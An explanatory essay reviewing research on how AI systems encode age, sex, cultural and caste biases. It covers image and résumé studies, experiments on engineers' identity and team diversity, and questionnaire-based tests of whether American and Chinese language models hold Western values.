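Researchers collected the pictures that Google showed for 3,495 English terms for kinds of people, such as "doctor" and "neighbour". Three American coders judged the sex and age group of each face. The study also used existing collections from Wikipedia, the film database IMDb, Flickr and YouTube, bringing the total to nearly 1.4 million images and videos. Women appeared younger than men across all the sources. The coders' own stereotypes cannot explain this, because the gap also appeared among celebrities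 whose dates of birth were known. Women were 6.5 years younger than men in the IMDb pictures and 5.4 years younger in one set from Google.

The team then looked for the same pattern in text using nine language models, mainly GPT-2 Large, which OpenAI released in 2019. They wrote 50 sentences about males and 50 matching ones about females, such as "he is a boy" and "she is a girl", and did the same for youth and old age. They then measured how close the model placed each of the 3,495 terms to each set of sentences. Terms more strongly associated with males also tended to be more strongly associated with old age, with a correlation of 0.87. The model associated "chairman of the board" with being old and male, and "intern" with being young and female. The other eight models, which had different training data, showed the same pattern.

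The comparison with the census makes the study important, because the 0.87 alone could have meant that men really do hold the jobs that people reach later in life. The researchers matched 867 of their terms to census occupations and compared the ages of men and women in five broad industries. In sales, women were older than men in every census year they examined, but Google's pictures showed men as older. In management, the age gap was wider in the pictures than in any of those census years. A model that learned from these pictures would learn a falsehood about the workforce, introduced by the people who take, publish and select pictures before any training began.

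This leaves open who those people were. Film studios may cast younger women, in which case IMDb accurately records the studios' preferences. The age gap was larger for occupations with higher status and pay, as feminist critics of these systems would expect, but the correlations were only about 0.1. Guilbeault and colleagues ask whether the shortage of women among online contributors causes the distortion and suggest that a more equal mix might reduce it, but they did not test this. Comparing the strength of the bias in text from websites with different proportions of women would be a simple first step. If it were equally strong everywhere, the sex of the contributors would be an unlikely cause.

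An experiment with 459 Americans tested whether the pictures affect people. One group searched Google for images of occupations and uploaded one for each, while the other searched for unrelated things such as apples and guitars. Everyone then estimated the average age of people in various occupations. Participants who had uploaded a picture of a woman estimated an age 5.46 years lower than those who had uploaded a picture of a man for the same occupation. Much of that difference probably existed before the search, because participants chose their own pictures, and people who imagine a job as young and female may pick a young woman. The group that searched for unrelated things already gave estimates 2.15 years lower for jobs they associated with women. Searching for images of occupations widened this gap by 0.84 years, which is a better measure of Google's effect.

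About half of the participants were women, and the results held when the researchers adjusted for participants' sex. This makes it less likely that only men hold the stereotype. The interpretation claim depends on whether men and women hold it equally strongly, and showing that would take separate results for each sex.

Finally, the researchers asked ChatGPT, which they identify as GPT-4o mini, to write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations, using 16 male and 16 female names. On average, the women in these résumés were 1.6 years younger than the men and had 0.92 fewer years of relevant experience. The model then scored each résumé from 1 to 100. Older applicants scored higher, and age helped men more than women, so older men got the highest scores.

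The difference in scores was small. Each additional year of age raised a man's score by about 0.04 points more than a woman's, or 1.2 points over thirty years. That could still matter to an employer who interviews only the top few applicants. Science News reports in *Biased online images train AI bots to see women as younger* that young men scored lower than young women, so the result does not show that ChatGPT simply prefers men. ChatGPT was also scoring résumés it had written itself, with different careers for men and women, so this was not a matched-pair audit like Gao and colleagues'.

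The version of ChatGPT that the study tested is several generations old, and most of the other models are older still. It is slightly uncertain which version it was, because the paper dates the résumés to June 2024 and OpenAI did not release GPT-4o mini until July. The benchmark, coders and participants were also all American. The researchers got similar results when they collected Google's pictures from six cities around the world, so the bias in the pictures is not confined to searches made in the United States. But without workforce figures from those countries, nobody can tell whether the pictures misrepresent the workforce there too.

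### What the make-up of the data cannot explain

Two models trained on the same web text can behave differently, because fine-tuning can weaken or reverse what they learned in the first phase, as Bhatia and colleagues' experiments on immigration suggest. This happens even with language. When Takase and Honda repeated their test on fine-tuned versions of Llama 2, the correlation with Meta's published ranking of languages fell from about 0.8 to about 0.6. Later training may also explain why Gao and colleagues found no preference for men in any model after GPT-3.5-turbo.

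In *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning*, Plum, Lutgen and colleagues (2025) review studies in which models default to Western norms and conclude that fine-tuning on survey answers only partly corrects this default. In Stanford University's *Researchers uncover AI bias against older working women*, Guilbeault calls companies' reliance on filters "simplistic" because filters can miss biases that combine sex with age.

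ChatGPT's résumé scores are consistent with his criticism. A developer who compared only the scores of young women and young men would have found no disadvantage for women and missed the advantage for older men. If developers mostly correct the biases they test for, the biases that remain depend partly on what they think to check.

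## Who builds AI systems and whether their identity changes the results

Developers' identities may affect what they think to check, and most developers are men. Women made up 26% of the people American employers hired into AI roles in 2025, compared with half of those hired into other occupations, according to LinkedIn data in Axios' *Women are missing out on the AI jobs boom*. *Women only accounted for 26% of hires in jobs with AI skills* (Burleigh, 2026) also gives LinkedIn figures for particular jobs.

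| Role | Women's share | Typical pay |
|---|---|---|
| Director of AI | 26% | About $300,000 |
| Head of AI | 20% | $236,000 |
| Member of technical staff | 18% | $223,000 (Axios) or $245,000 (Burleigh) |
| Data annotator | About 50% | $51,000 |

By either figure, technical staff earn more than four times as much as annotators and have much more say over the product. Women hold 13% of the top technical posts at AI companies across 27 countries.

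Men are also the majority of AI authors and inventors in countries outside the West. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts these authors and inventors in 21 countries, not including China. In 2025, women were 27.7% of them in the United States, 27.4% in Britain, 21.8% in Germany and 28.0% in India. The highest share was in Saudi Arabia (32.3%) and the lowest in Japan (17.5%).

These shares have hardly changed since 2010 in almost all of the countries. The World Economic Forum (2025) reports more progress on LinkedIn, where women made up 23.5% of the people listing AI engineering skills in 2018 and 29.4% in early 2025. Both trends can be real, since adding a skill to a profile is easier than publishing a paper or inventing something.

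### How Western are American labs?

Many AI researchers at American institutions grew up elsewhere. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) studied a sample of 675 researchers with papers at the 2019 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They used the country of each researcher's first degree as a rough guide to origin. Of those working at American institutions, 31% earned their first degree in the United States, 27% in China, 11% in India and 11% in Europe.

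The Chinese share then grew. KrASIA reports that 38% of top AI researchers at American organisations in 2022 had graduated from Chinese universities. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* gives a combined American and Chinese share of 75%, so the American share was about 37%. At the 2025 conference, the two shares were still about equal, at roughly 35% each.

Western men made up about 30% of leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, by a rough estimate. Of these researchers, 42% had an American or European first degree, and the estimate assumes that 72% of that group were men, as among American authors and inventors in Stanford HAI's data. It is rough because it combines two datasets and leaves out Canadians and Australians. It suggests that Western men are heavily over-represented relative to the world's population, but are probably a minority of the leading researchers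 even in the United States.

A supporter of the thesis could reply that people absorb the outlook of the places where they study and work. Sheehan and Zhuang traced the 100 researchers in the sample who had Chinese first degrees and worked at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, 41 of them in companies and 40 as professors. Ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities. One of them, Yang Zhilin, studied at Tsinghua University in Beijing, took a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon in Pittsburgh and returned to China to found Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. It is hard to tell whether his outlook is Western, even knowing where he took his first degree.

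This reply relies on the institutional version of the thesis, in which the outlook belongs to the lab and women who work there can acquire it too. People in this workforce are also more likely to have a degree than to be male. CIO Dive reports that 91% of AI jobs go to people with at least a bachelor's degree and 74% go to men.

Stanford HAI attributes 50 of 2025's 95 notable AI models to the United States, 30 to China and five to South Korea. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba released 42 of the 95, so a few companies' policies could matter more than the origins of thousands of researchers.

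### Four hundred engineers and a maths test

The best test of whether engineers' identity affects their systems is a field experiment. In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) asked each of about 400 machine-learning engineers to write a program that predicted people's maths scores from biographical details of the kind found on a job application, then apply it to 20,000 people who were not in the training data. The details and scores came from an international survey of adult skills run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

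About four-fifths of the engineers were attending a machine-learning bootcamp at a large research university, where the task was graded homework. The rest were freelancers with an average of nearly four years' experience. The sample was 71% male. It was 52% East Asian, 28% White, 15% Indian and about 5% Black or Latino.

The researchers randomly assigned each engineer to one of four groups. One group got training data that represented the population, and the other three got a biased sample. In a registered plan also called *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) describe this sample as made up of people who fit stereotypes about who is good at maths, so it was slanted against women. Of the three groups with biased data, one got no further help, one got a reminder that algorithms can be biased, and one got the reminder plus a short guide to correcting an unrepresentative sample.

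| Training data | Help given | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Biased | None | The baseline for comparison |
| Representative | None | Less bias, and engineers worked longer |
| Biased | Reminder | More accurate, mainly because predictions varied less and not because bias fell |
| Biased | Reminder and guide | Less bias among engineers who understood the guide, but most did not follow it and did worse than those with only the reminder |

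The researchers knew everybody's real score, so they could check whether a program underrated women. They also ran a matched-pair audit that changed only a candidate's recorded sex, so they did not need names to signal it.

Biased data caused most of the bias. About a third of the benefit of better data came indirectly, because engineers with better data worked harder and responded more to incentives. Cowgill and colleagues could measure this response because they randomly varied the rewards for accuracy.

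Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women, minority engineers, or engineers with low scores on a test of implicit bias wrote less biased programs than other engineers. The test measured how strongly the engineers associated men with careers and women with family. These results are a serious problem for the version of the thesis in which men's attitudes get into a system through the code they write.

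The result does not rule out a small difference. If 29% of 400 engineers were women, there were about 116 of them, or 29 in each condition. There were only about 20 Black or Latino engineers in the experiment, too few to learn much about either group. The incentives may also have hidden a difference. The researchers judged every program on a representative population, so an engineer who let a stereotype distort the predictions risked a lower grade or a smaller bonus. Companies often don't measure this kind of error, so an engineer's own assumptions might matter more there.

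Identity did affect which mistakes the engineers made. Two men's programs were more likely to be wrong about the same people in the same direction. When the researchers averaged a man's predictions with a woman's, some of the errors cancelled out and accuracy improved.

A little algebra shows why. Suppose that two engineers' errors have the same variance, σ², which measures how widely the errors spread, and that the correlation between them is ρ. Then:

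Variance of the averaged error = σ²(1 + ρ)/2

As a hypothetical example, if the correlation ρ between the two programs' errors is 0.8, averaging their predictions reduces the variance by only 10%. If ρ is 0.2, the reduction is 40%. But averaging can't remove an error that both programs share. If a man's program and a woman's program both rate women five points too low, the average is also five points too low. The finding therefore supports mixed teams much more strongly as a way to improve accuracy than as a cure for bias against women. The engineers also worked alone, and the researchers combined their predictions afterwards. A real team might reach a better answer through discussion, or it might adopt the most senior person's answer.

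VentureBeat covered the study under a headline that singled out white men. It then corrected the headline and the article, saying it had misinterpreted the findings, and the new version says that everyone was "more or less equally biased". The corrected article concludes that diverse teams reduce the chance of "compounding biases", but the paper's result concerns prediction errors in general. The original headline also fit the sample poorly, since fewer than three in ten of the engineers were White.

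The correlated errors give some support to the idea that men approach problems alike. The men might have chosen similar techniques, for example, which would produce similar mistakes without any shared view of women. The errors would support the thesis only if they favoured men, and men's programs were no more biased than women's.

### Company policy and programmers' attitudes

Most engineers work towards goals that their employer sets. Two companies could hire similar people and still build models with different political leanings if their managers set different goals.

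Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, compared 19 models from American, Chinese, Russian, Arab and other developers. They asked each model to describe 3,991 political figures, using whichever of the United Nations' six official languages it supported. They then gave each description back to the same model in a new conversation and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. This avoided asking models for their opinions directly, since the answers to such questions often change with the wording.

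American models answering in English were much more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists than Chinese models answering in Chinese. Models from Western countries also tended to prefer figures associated with equality, minority groups and human rights. The same model could give more or less Western answers depending on the language of the question.

Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini favoured people associated with progressive causes, while Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, was relatively more favourable to those associated with national sovereignty and centralised authority. Meta's models were closer to Gemini, and those of OpenAI and Anthropic were closer to Grok. In China, Alibaba's Qwen was more favourable to sustainability and disadvantaged groups than Baidu's model, which put more weight on economic strategy and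 central planning. Buyl and colleagues suggest that Baidu was aiming at the Chinese market and Alibaba at an international one.

These differences are hard to explain by the sex or nationality of the staff, since Google and xAI are both American companies in an industry where men hold most of the technical jobs. Different policies on data and fine-tuning are a more likely cause, but the study cannot confirm this because Buyl and colleagues did not try to identify what caused the differences. They use "creators" to mean companies and regions, and they did not survey the people who made the models. The ratings also depend on how each model interprets its own prose. A model that interprets a neutral biography as praise would appear favorable to more people. The models date from 2024, and their successors may rank differently.

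Programmers' own attitudes could still matter where their employer gives them some discretion. Román Almánzar, Grüning and Edinger-Schons (2024), in *'It wasn't me'*, recruited 263 programmers living in the United States, three-quarters of them men. The programmers read one of two versions of a short text that supposedly described leading experts' views. One version said that programmers share responsibility for preventing bias, and the other said that their job is technical and that fairness is other people's responsibility. The programmers then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how far they intended to correct bias. They also answered questions about whether society should try to make groups more equal.

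| Programmer's attitude | Told fairness is others' job | Told they share responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| More accepting of inequality between groups | 3.71 | 5.02 |
| Less accepting of inequality between groups | 5.61 | 5.70 |

The gap between the two attitude groups was 1.90 points when the text excused programmers from responsibility. It fell by almost two-thirds, to 0.68, when the text described them as sharing responsibility. If intentions carry over into work, an employer could offset much of the difference in attitudes just by telling programmers that fairness is part of their job.

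The study also found that women were less accepting of inequality than men, scoring 2.00 against 3.19 on a seven-point scale. So hiring more women might raise the number of programmers who want to correct bias, even though Román Almánzar and colleagues found no sign that the text affected men and women differently. But a person's attitude toward inequality predicts their intentions better than their sex does, since many men reject group inequality and some women accept it.

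However, the programmers only stated their intentions, shortly after reading what experts supposedly wanted from them, and some may have repeated the message without believing it. Cowgill and colleagues, by contrast, reminded engineers to think about bias and then measured what their programs did. Accuracy improved, but mainly for reasons other than a fall in bias. Good intentions may achieve little without better data or the skill to correct existing data.

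### What a mixed team could change

Women have a claim to a fair share of well-paid AI jobs whether or not they write less biased code. The further argument that mixed teams build fairer systems depends on what those teams get to decide.

The engineers in Cowgill and colleagues' experiment didn't choose what to predict, who would use the predictions or what data to collect. Their target was a test score, which is much less open to dispute than a manager's rating. *Diversity in Sociotechnical Machine Learning Systems* (2021) discusses the experiment and warns against treating diversity as a cure-all. It argues that people who call for diverse teams should say how diversity is supposed to help, because vague calls encourage token gestures. A mixed team might help when formulating the problem, for example by noticing that hours at work are a poor measure of parents' output. An experiment that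 began after someone had chosen the measure would not show that benefit.

Magalhães, de Souza Santos and colleagues (2026) tested this earlier stage in an experiment, *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness*. They asked 27 pairs of software students to rank 24 proposed features for an AI system that would help a bank approve loans. Three reviewers had classified eight features as promoting fairness, eight as risking unfairness and eight as neutral. One of the risky features would have flagged applicants from low-income neighbourhoods for extra scrutiny. In 13 pairs, at least one student identified as LGBTQIA+, and in the other 14, both students identified as heterosexual.

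The LGBTQ-diverse pairs rejected more of the risky features than the other pairs, 5.23 on average against 4.29. But they gave top priority to fewer of the features that promoted fairness, 1.69 against 2.21. Adding the two scores gives 6.92 against 6.50 out of a possible 16, a difference of less than half a feature per pair. Magalhães and colleagues considered the sample too small for statistical tests, so the title claims more than the experiment can support. The researchers chose sexual orientation as the trait to analyse after the sessions, because it divided the pairs into groups of similar size. The pairs may have differed in other ways, such as sex or work experience, that affected their choices.

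Interviews give a better idea of how a mixed team might help. For *The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development*, de Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhaes (2026) spoke to 25 people working on four AI projects at a software company in Brazil and Portugal. One said that having a deaf colleague led the team to reconsider how people would interact with the product. Others recalled mixed teams noticing that a system treated men's experience as the default. These examples are plausible, but they are people's own accounts of their teams. The study did not compare the finished products with those of more uniform teams, so we can't tell from it how many faults the mixed teams missed.

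One person can make a large difference when a team is looking for faults, because only one member has to notice a fault for the whole team to learn of it. For example, someone with relevant personal experience might have a 50% chance of spotting a particular fault, while anyone else has a 5% chance. If five people without that experience search independently, there is about a 23% chance that at least one of them finds it (1 − 0.95⁵). Replacing one of them with someone who has the experience raises the chance to about 59% (1 − 0.5 × 0.95⁴). If the team were instead averaging its members' predictions, the new member's prediction would get only a fifth of the weight.

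The example depends on the idea that experience strongly affects what people notice, which researchers still need to establish. In one striking case, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, two Black women, exposed high error rates for darker-skinned women in commercial face-analysis software. But sex and race are only rough guides to experience, since a man who has taken time off to care for a parent may also question a rule against employment gaps.

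Noticing a fault doesn't help if managers ignore it. Researchers could test whether teams both find and fix faults by giving them an open-ended task, such as designing a hiring system, and letting them choose the target, the data and the checks. They would randomly vary the mix of people on each team and whether the team could delay the release. If mixed teams found more faults but fixed them only when they could delay the release, companies would need to change who has authority as well as whom they hire.

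## Whether language models hold Western values

If developers passed on their own outlook to their models, Chinese and American companies should produce models with noticeably different values. Researchers have tested this by giving models the questionnaires that social scientists give to people, then checking which countries' answers are closest to the models' answers.

### Putting a model on the map

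Many of these studies use the World Values Survey, which has asked people about religion, family, politics and morality since the 1980s. Its seventh wave, from 2017 to 2022, covered 66 countries. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used such surveys to develop a map of the world's societies. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) lists the ten measures the map is based on.

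The vertical axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values. People at the traditional end say that God is very important in their lives, want more respect for authority, take pride in their nationality and think abortion is never justifiable. They would rather teach children obedience and faith than independence. The horizontal axis runs from survival to self-expression. According to *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026), people at the survival end put security first, say they are not very happy, are wary of trusting others, would not sign a petition and think homosexuality is never justifiable.

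A country's position is the average of its people's scores on the two axes. To place a model on the same axes, researchers ask it the same questions and score its answers the same way. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) uses identical scoring for people and models, so any gap between them comes from the answers. A model has no nationality, so researchers usually tell it whom to answer as. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, used instructions such as "You are an average human being responding to the following survey question."

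Early studies found that language models leaned Western. In *Which Humans?* (2023), Atari, Xue and colleagues reported that models answered psychological questionnaires unlike people anywhere. On tests of thinking style, the models most resembled people from WEIRD societies, broadly the rich Western democracies. The resemblance fell steeply the less WEIRD a society was, with a correlation of −0.70.

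Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, compared answers from five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, with answers from national surveys. All five models gave answers close to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Telling the later models to answer as someone from a particular country brought them closer to that country's survey answers in 71–81% of cases. But all five models came from one American company, so the study could not separate the company's influence from that of the English-language text that almost every developer relies on.

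### Chinese models and American answers

*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models from Chinese companies and ten from American ones. It used 19 World Values Survey questions about whether acts such as divorce, euthanasia and terrorism can be justified. It also used the 36 statements of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which measures how much weight people give to care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. Each model answered every question 20 times in each condition, and the researchers averaged the results.

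They then compared each model's pattern of answers with the patterns of individual Chinese and American respondents. Some people give high ratings to everything, so the researchers first adjusted each set of answers to have the same average and spread. Someone who rates three acts 8, 5 and 2 then matches someone who rates them 6, 5 and 4, because both put the acts in the same order with the same relative gaps. Their measure, cosine similarity, is 1 for identical patterns, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

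On both questionnaires, the models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the World Values Survey questions, their similarity to Chinese respondents was on average 0.30 lower than their similarity to Americans. This gap was only 0.03 smaller for Chinese models than for American ones. The main analysis of these questions left out five models, two of them Chinese, because they refused to answer some items, such as the one on abortion.

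Haslett and colleagues also questioned the models in Chinese and told them they were Chinese nationals. Both changes increased similarity only slightly. On the World Values Survey questions, it rose by 0.042 when the language matched the respondents' nationality and by 0.038 when the assigned nationality matched it.

The moral questionnaire gives weaker evidence than the survey because even the Chinese participants' average answers were slightly closer to those of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese people. This could happen if Americans agree with one another more than Chinese people do, because almost any sensible set of answers would then look somewhat American. Haslett and colleagues checked for this and found that every model tilted towards Americans substantially more than the Chinese average did. The measure may therefore exaggerate the models' resemblance to Americans,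 but it does not account for all of that resemblance.

A few subjects account for much of the result. The models and the Americans rated homosexuality and casual sex as more justifiable than the Chinese respondents did, and they rated corporal punishment and wrongly claiming government benefits as less justifiable. On the moral questionnaire, the main difference was that the models and the Americans rated statements about care much higher. The Chinese models were, if anything, slightly more accepting of homosexuality than the American ones.

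These are liberal positions that many Americans reject, which fits the progressive tilt in chatbots' political answers. The study compared only two countries, and a model that is closer to Americans than to Chinese people might be closer still to Swedes or Uruguayans. Haslett and colleagues also did not compare the models with American men and women separately, so the results support the "Western" part of the thesis but are not evidence for or against the "male" part.

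The makeup of the companies' staff does not easily explain the findings. China's government requires models to reflect socialist values, yet Chinese developers produced models that gave American-looking answers. Haslett and colleagues suggest three causes, though they cannot test any of them because the companies are secretive. English dominates the available text. Some Chinese developers may have trained their models on the output of American ones, as OpenAI has alleged of DeepSeek. Developers everywhere also fine-tune models to avoid harm, which could raise the models' ratings for care.

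Buyl and colleagues, by contrast, found that Chinese and American models described political figures in clearly different ways. The two results are compatible if developers influence their models strongly on the subjects they care about and weakly on others. Chinese developers and regulators, for example, may pay much closer attention to what a model writes about Hong Kong activists than to what it writes about casual sex.

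### Qwen and DeepSeek

Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion in *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*. They asked two American and two Chinese models whether they agreed with 281 statements from the debating website Kialo, such as "Unpaid internships should be banned". They scored the answers on six dimensions that the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede used to compare national cultures. Agreeing to ban unpaid internships, for example, counts as low on power distance, the dimension that measures how far people accept unequal power.

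Negru and colleagues scored each model on all the relevant statements and found that Qwen matched Chinese values, while DeepSeek differed from them on power distance, achievement and indulgence. Their abstract says that models reflect the values of the countries that developed them, but the comparison behind this claim used only the statements on which the American and Chinese pairs of models disagreed, which makes the difference between the pairs look larger than it is. These are the scores for those three dimensions and for individualism, on a scale from −2 to +2, with each model answering in its developers' main language.

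| Dimension | GPT-4.1 | Llama 3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power distance | −0.10 | −0.52 | −0.43 | −0.04 |
| Individualism | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Achievement and distinct gender roles | −0.33 | −0.58 | −0.55 | 0.00 |
| Indulgence | −0.34 | 0.02 | 0.11 | −0.70 |

DeepSeek scored close to Llama on power distance and achievement, and highest of the four models on indulgence, although China is a restrained society by Hofstede's scores. Negru and colleagues think the two Chinese models may reflect different sides of Chinese culture, one Confucian respect for authority and the other socialist equality. They also suggest that DeepSeek's developers may have had international users in mind.

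Even Qwen matches Chinese values only loosely. Its scores for power distance and individualism were almost the same as GPT-4.1's, although Chinese and American people differ a good deal on both. The scoring also has weaknesses. The same four model families decided which statements measured which dimension. The people who checked a sample of those decisions came from the United States and Europe, and no Chinese speaker checked the translations.

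In Haslett and colleagues' experiment, the same 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen answered more like Americans. So one model can look Chinese or American depending on the questions and the method of comparison. Plum and colleagues describe another comparison, by Karinshak and colleagues, that used open-ended answers. It found similarities between Chinese and American models, but also systematic differences in how they rank values. Simple questionnaires may miss such differences.

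### How much the answers depend on the question

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested whether models give stable answers. They put 180 survey questions to five leading models of the time and changed only the format, by reversing the order of the options or asking for an option's full text instead of its number. These changes often moved a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries in people's answers, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1 across 15 countries.

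In another test, the models had to answer as people from each of the 15 countries. With a standard prompt, the gap between their answers and people's answers was on average about six times the gap between different countries' answers. When a program optimised the prompt using real survey answers, the models' gap fell to about twice the gap between countries. This is consistent with the improvement that Tao and colleagues found, because an answer can move towards a country's average and still be far from it.

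Earlier researchers made GPT-4o choose between saving lives in different countries, and reported that it valued American lives less than Chinese ones, and Chinese lives less than Pakistani ones. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison for 11 countries with an option to express no preference, and GPT-4o chose that option every time. If the forced choices had favoured Americans, critics could have cited them as strong evidence for the thesis.

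Khan and colleagues finally warn against generalising from a few subjects. They grouped countries by one or two of Hofstede's dimensions, then by all six. The two groupings matched little better than chance, both for real people and for models imitating them. A model that agrees with Americans about divorce may therefore disagree with them about obedience or thrift. The researchers recommend choosing methods in advance and trying to disprove one's own results, but they do not conclude that such tests are worthless.

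Nguyen and Ahmad measured this instability on the Inglehart-Welzel map itself. They asked twelve models the ten questions in 30 wordings, made up of ten descriptions of the imagined respondent in each of three tones: neutral, friendly and combative. They also repeated one wording ten times to see how much the answers varied by chance. Then they calculated a ratio for each model on each question:

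Noise-to-signal ratio = (seed noise + wording noise) / spread between models

Each quantity is a standard deviation. Seed noise, named after the random seed that starts each run, is the variation when a model gets the same prompt again. Wording noise is the variation across the 30 wordings. The spread between models is the variation among the twelve models' average answers. If the ratio is above 1, a model's answers vary more between attempts than the models differ from one another.

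On a four-point scale, GPT-4o's answers to the question about happiness varied by 0.32 across random seeds and by 0.38 across different wordings. Together, these two sources of noise add up to 0.70, which is 1.19 times the spread of 0.59 between models.

In 49 of the 117 cases that Nguyen and Ahmad could measure (42%), the ratio was above 1, and the highest was 5.56. They acknowledge that adding the two kinds of noise is a cautious choice. If the two are independent, the usual way to combine them is to take the square root of the sum of their squares. For GPT-4o and happiness, that gives about 0.50 / 0.59 = 0.84, which is below the threshold of 1. The share of unreliable answers would therefore be lower under this formula.

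Models can lean Western as a group even when the ratio is high. If every model scored the acceptability of divorce between 8.9 and 9.1 out of 10, all of them would clearly accept divorce, but their scores would be so close that even slight noise would push the ratio above 1. The ratio tests only whether researchers can tell one model from another.

All ten of the models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place on the map were in the self-expression half, including four Chinese ones. Their average position was (2.97, 0.59), close to the (3.35, 0.50) that Tao and colleagues had found for OpenAI's models. On the other axis, the models ranged from −1.72 to 3.96, so they were similar mainly in self-expression. Individual positions were unreliable. A change of tone moved Mistral 7B by 2.4 units, about the distance between some countries, and GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini were about three units apart.

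Nguyen and Ahmad doubt that training data fully explains the lean. AceGPT, a model adapted for Arabic speakers, could have tested that explanation, but it refused the question about national pride and so could not be placed on the map. Llama 3.1 8B refused the questions on homosexuality and abortion. Models tend to refuse sensitive questions, which are often the ones on which cultures differ most. All the study's questions were also in English, and nine of the twelve models were small open ones, which people seldom use as everyday chatbots.

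Asking a language model a question in another language may not produce answers that reflect another culture's values. *Clash of Languages* (2026) compared models' political answers in 16 languages and grouped the languages by how similar the answers were. The groups barely matched the political scientist Samuel Huntington's division of the world into civilisations such as Western, Islamic and Hindu. The typical score was 0.03 on an index where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the match expected by chance. The language of a question does affect the answer, but the effect varies by topic.

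### What models write in Arabic

Questionnaires elicit opinions that a model may never express in ordinary use. CAMeL, a set of tests that Tarek Naous and colleagues published in 2024, instead examines how models handle everyday Arabic text. A typical item is an Arabic sentence with a gap for a name, food or drink, and the researchers compare how likely a model is to fill it with an Arab or a Western option. The paper's title, *Having Beer after Prayer?*, refers to the kind of completion that would surprise an observant Muslim.

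Both multilingual and Arabic-specific models tended to prefer the Western options. VentureBeat's *Large language models exhibit significant Western cultural bias, study finds* shows examples from GPT-4 and JAIS-Chat, an Arabic model. The tests also covered writing stories, judging whether a text is positive or negative, and recognising names. According to Plum and colleagues, some of the models stereotyped Arab characters or treated them unfairly.

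This is better evidence of a Western default than a position on a map, because nobody has to tell the model whom to imagine and the task resembles real use. The use of Arabic indicates something about the likely reader, so a Western answer is harder to defend than it would be in English. However, the models are now old, and a preference for Western drinks doesn't show that a model holds Western views on authority or family.

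Part of the cause may be technical. Plum and colleagues describe later work by Naous and Wei Xu on how models split text into tokens. Some common Arabic words have several meanings, and models may have seen too few examples of each meaning to represent it well. Other languages also use the Arabic script, which adds to the confusion. This would be the kind of failure the statistical account predicts. It makes a model worse at handling Arab culture, but no one's outlook plays a part except in the decision to collect so little Arabic.

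Other tests show similar gaps in knowledge. CulturalBench has 1,696 questions about life in 45 regions, and people answer about 92% of them correctly. On its hardest version, leading models of the time scored between roughly 30% and 60%, and they did worst on regions such as the Middle East and North Africa. In NormAD, models read about 2,600 short stories from 75 countries and judged whether the characters behaved acceptably. Even when researchers stated the local rule, so that models didn't need to know it already, the best model got only about 82% right, compared with 95% for people.

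### Hierarchies that are not Western

We would not expect models to rank Indians by caste if they simply reproduced the outlook of Western men. Caste is a hereditary hierarchy in South Asia. Brahmins, traditionally priests and teachers, are at the top, and Dalits, whom higher castes once called untouchable, are outside and below the main system.

In *Sima AIunty*, Naik, Kar and colleagues (2026) gave five families of models real profiles from the Indian matchmaking site Shaadi.com. They varied the candidate's caste and income and asked for ratings of social acceptance, marital stability and cultural compatibility. The models rated matches within a caste highest, up to about 30% higher on average than matches between castes. Ratings fell as the distance between the castes grew. At the same distance, the models generally favoured the higher-caste candidate, and they penalised Dalits further.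 The pattern appeared across the models, which included GPT, Gemini, Llama, Qwen and the Indian model BharatGPT.

Naik and colleagues told the models to judge each profile from the point of view of a bride or groom of a stated caste, which limits what we can conclude from the results. In a 2012 survey, only about 5% of Indian marriages were between castes, so a model that predicts disapproval may be describing Indian society accurately. The ratings would still be harmful if a matchmaking service used them to decide whose profiles to show, because that would help keep people marrying within their caste.

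*ImplicitBBQ* (2026) tests models for stereotypes about caste and other traits. It describes people through characteristics typical of their group, without naming the group. When the text gives too little information to answer a question, an unbiased model should decline to choose between the people described. A score of 0 means no lean towards the stereotype. On these questions, caste had the highest average score of any trait among the open models, at 0.60, and Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.71. Two commercial models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, showed less bias, scoring 0.23 and 0.15. When the text gave enough information to answer, the open models' scores fell to between 0.03 and 0.14.

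Gender had the lowest bias scores in the same test, with several models near zero. Developers in the United States have worked on gender bias for a decade but are much less familiar with caste. The contrast is consistent with a Western slant in which biases developers choose to remove, even though the caste bias itself comes from elsewhere. *ImplicitBBQ* can't confirm this explanation because it tested finished models. Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning would help, since caste and gender bias should start at similar levels if developers' priorities caused the difference.

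Chinese models show the problem too. *AMBEDKAR* (2025) tested which caste names models fill in when a sentence leaves the caste blank, and found that DeepSeek V3 was strongly skewed towards dominant castes such as Brahmins and Banias. DeepSeek's developers presumably had no stake in the Indian caste system. The skew most likely comes from text by or about Indians, because higher castes have had more opportunity to publish.

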